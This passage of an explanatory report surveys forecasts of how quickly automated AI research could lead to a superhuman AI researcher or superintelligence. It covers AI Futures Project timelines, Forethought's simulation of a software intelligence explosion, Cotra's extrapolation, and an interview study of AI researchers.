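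In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating that date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo put the coding speed-up at 2x and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. He equated full automation with a speed-up of 20x, which requires the excess to grow from 1 to 19. That takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it takes about 15 months.

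All three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters had to guess many of the inputs and acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The August version also added the time needed to train new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The group estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027.

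After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before the assessment, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

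Among only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date was February 2027. But the model had given the present situation almost no chance, so it is unlikely to predict the next few months precisely, and simpler extrapolations probably deserve more weight. Most of those give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The model's date also gets later if the simulations have to match a much smaller speed-up in May.

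Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the default outcome. But Mowshowitz also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who previously argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

### Forethought's simulation

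Davidson's later work leaves out the wider economy and focuses on the effects of better software alone. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates progress from the point at which a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In the simulation, better software adds to the AI labour, the supply of compute stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute is 1.

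The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges, over and over:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of research from doubling AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought has already lowered r to allow for fixed compute, so progress still accelerates when r is above 1.

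The results give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten years into one. For the same progress in four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate. Forethought assumes that growing compute supplied half of that progress, so software has to advance by six years' worth at its recent rate to produce three years of overall progress.

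The distance to the limits of software is the least certain input. Forethought estimates that the first AI systems able to automate research will learn 100 to a million times less efficiently than people. People are also far from the limit, because they see little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time on things unrelated to AI research. Forethought estimates that this leaves room for a further 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold improvement. The largest historical gain it cites is about 100-fold over three years, so these estimates go far beyond any observed gain.

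The AI 2027 scenario's median forecast is near the fast end of these results. Forethought roughly estimates that only about 20% of its simulations are faster.

### What happens if r changes

The table uses the formula behind the simulation, changing only r and ignoring the limits of software. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so with an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

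| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for three years of progress | Time for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 115% | 68 months | About 14,000 years |
| 1.2 | 97% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 2.4 | 89% | 3 months | 3 months |

Doubling r from its median saves about three months on the first three years of progress, while halving it adds more than five years because progress then slows down instead of speeding up. With r at 1.2, reducing the initial speed-up from 8 to 2 makes everything take four times as long, so three years of progress take about 25 months.

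The limits of software matter much more for ten years of progress than for three. In the full simulation, r falls as software approaches its limits. A company that starts with an r of 1.2 drops below 1 long before it has made ten years of progress, which is why that much progress in a year is unlikely in the simulation.

Small changes in the evidence can push r across the threshold. Forethought starts from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and doubles it, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems. It then raises the estimate to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Finally, it lowers the estimate to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because returns get worse over time.

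The factor of two in the first step is a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. The forecast is very sensitive to this factor. Using 1.7 and leaving the other steps unchanged lowers the final r to about 1.0, so progress would hardly accelerate.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that a median forecast may not be very informative when growth is exponential or hyperbolic, because the uncertainty expands so quickly. They accept that AI research could produce hyperbolic growth but expect friction to eventually bend the curve into an S-shape, though nobody knows when.

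### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra argued in November 2026 that naively extrapolating from METR's assessment leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that researchers will keep getting faster as AI improves.

A simple example shows how much depends on that assumption. If progress runs at twice its old speed, what used to be a year's progress takes six months. If each such block of progress doubles the speed again, the next block takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and ten blocks fit into a year. If each block raises the speed by only 20%, ten blocks take two and a half years. If the speed stays at twice the old rate, they take five years.

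The acceleration compounds only if AI's help grows faster than ideas get harder to find. By Anthropic's rough figures, AI's help came close to growing that fast only if r is about 2.

Lifland and colleagues report that a toy model by Davidson also gives about a year. But the model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration, so it doesn't independently support Cotra's assumption. A year is a plausible estimate of takeoff time only if AI progress is already compounding strongly.

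### What AI researchers expect

Forecasting models come from a fairly small group of people, many of whom cite one another. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked beyond this group in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewing 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

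Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets better at coding, takes over parts of research and eventually runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

They disagreed much more about what would happen along the way. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path of incremental improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. In sixteen interviews, participants expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. One company researcher thought people were wrong to imagine that somebody would suddenly get self-improvement working one day, because it was already happening gradually.

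Compute was the most commonly mentioned bottleneck, coming up in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce plenty of ideas. This fits with the AI Futures Project's focus on research taste.

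The split between company and university researchers is little evidence of who is right, because both groups have reasons to be biased. Company researchers see unreleased systems and have watched earlier predictions of limits fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards scepticism, and one said that raising such scenarios could make a researcher look like a crackpot.

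The sample wasn't random either. Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improvement, related workshops or recommendations from other participants. The interviews are also more than a year old. One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, which is about what Cotra now infers for Anthropic. Asking the same 25 people again would be useful.

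### A record of underestimates

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Compute and algorithms outpaced the assumptions in Davidson's 2023 model. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project said AI agents' coding had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the group had expected, and METR's assessment in November surprised the group again.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI progress is about to slow. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, even Kokotajlo thought progress on benchmarks would probably slow within a year or two. So far, progress at Anthropic has sped up instead.

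But people can repeatedly underestimate progress without progress accelerating. Suppose a forecaster expects some measure of capability to double every year, and it triples instead. The forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year, 2.25 after two and 3.4 after three. The error keeps growing even though the growth rate stays the same. To find evidence of compounding, forecasters would have to show that the growth rate had risen and that AI had caused the rise.

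The record does not support the most aggressive forecasts either. In August 2026, events were still moving more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, even by the AI Futures Project's own assessment.
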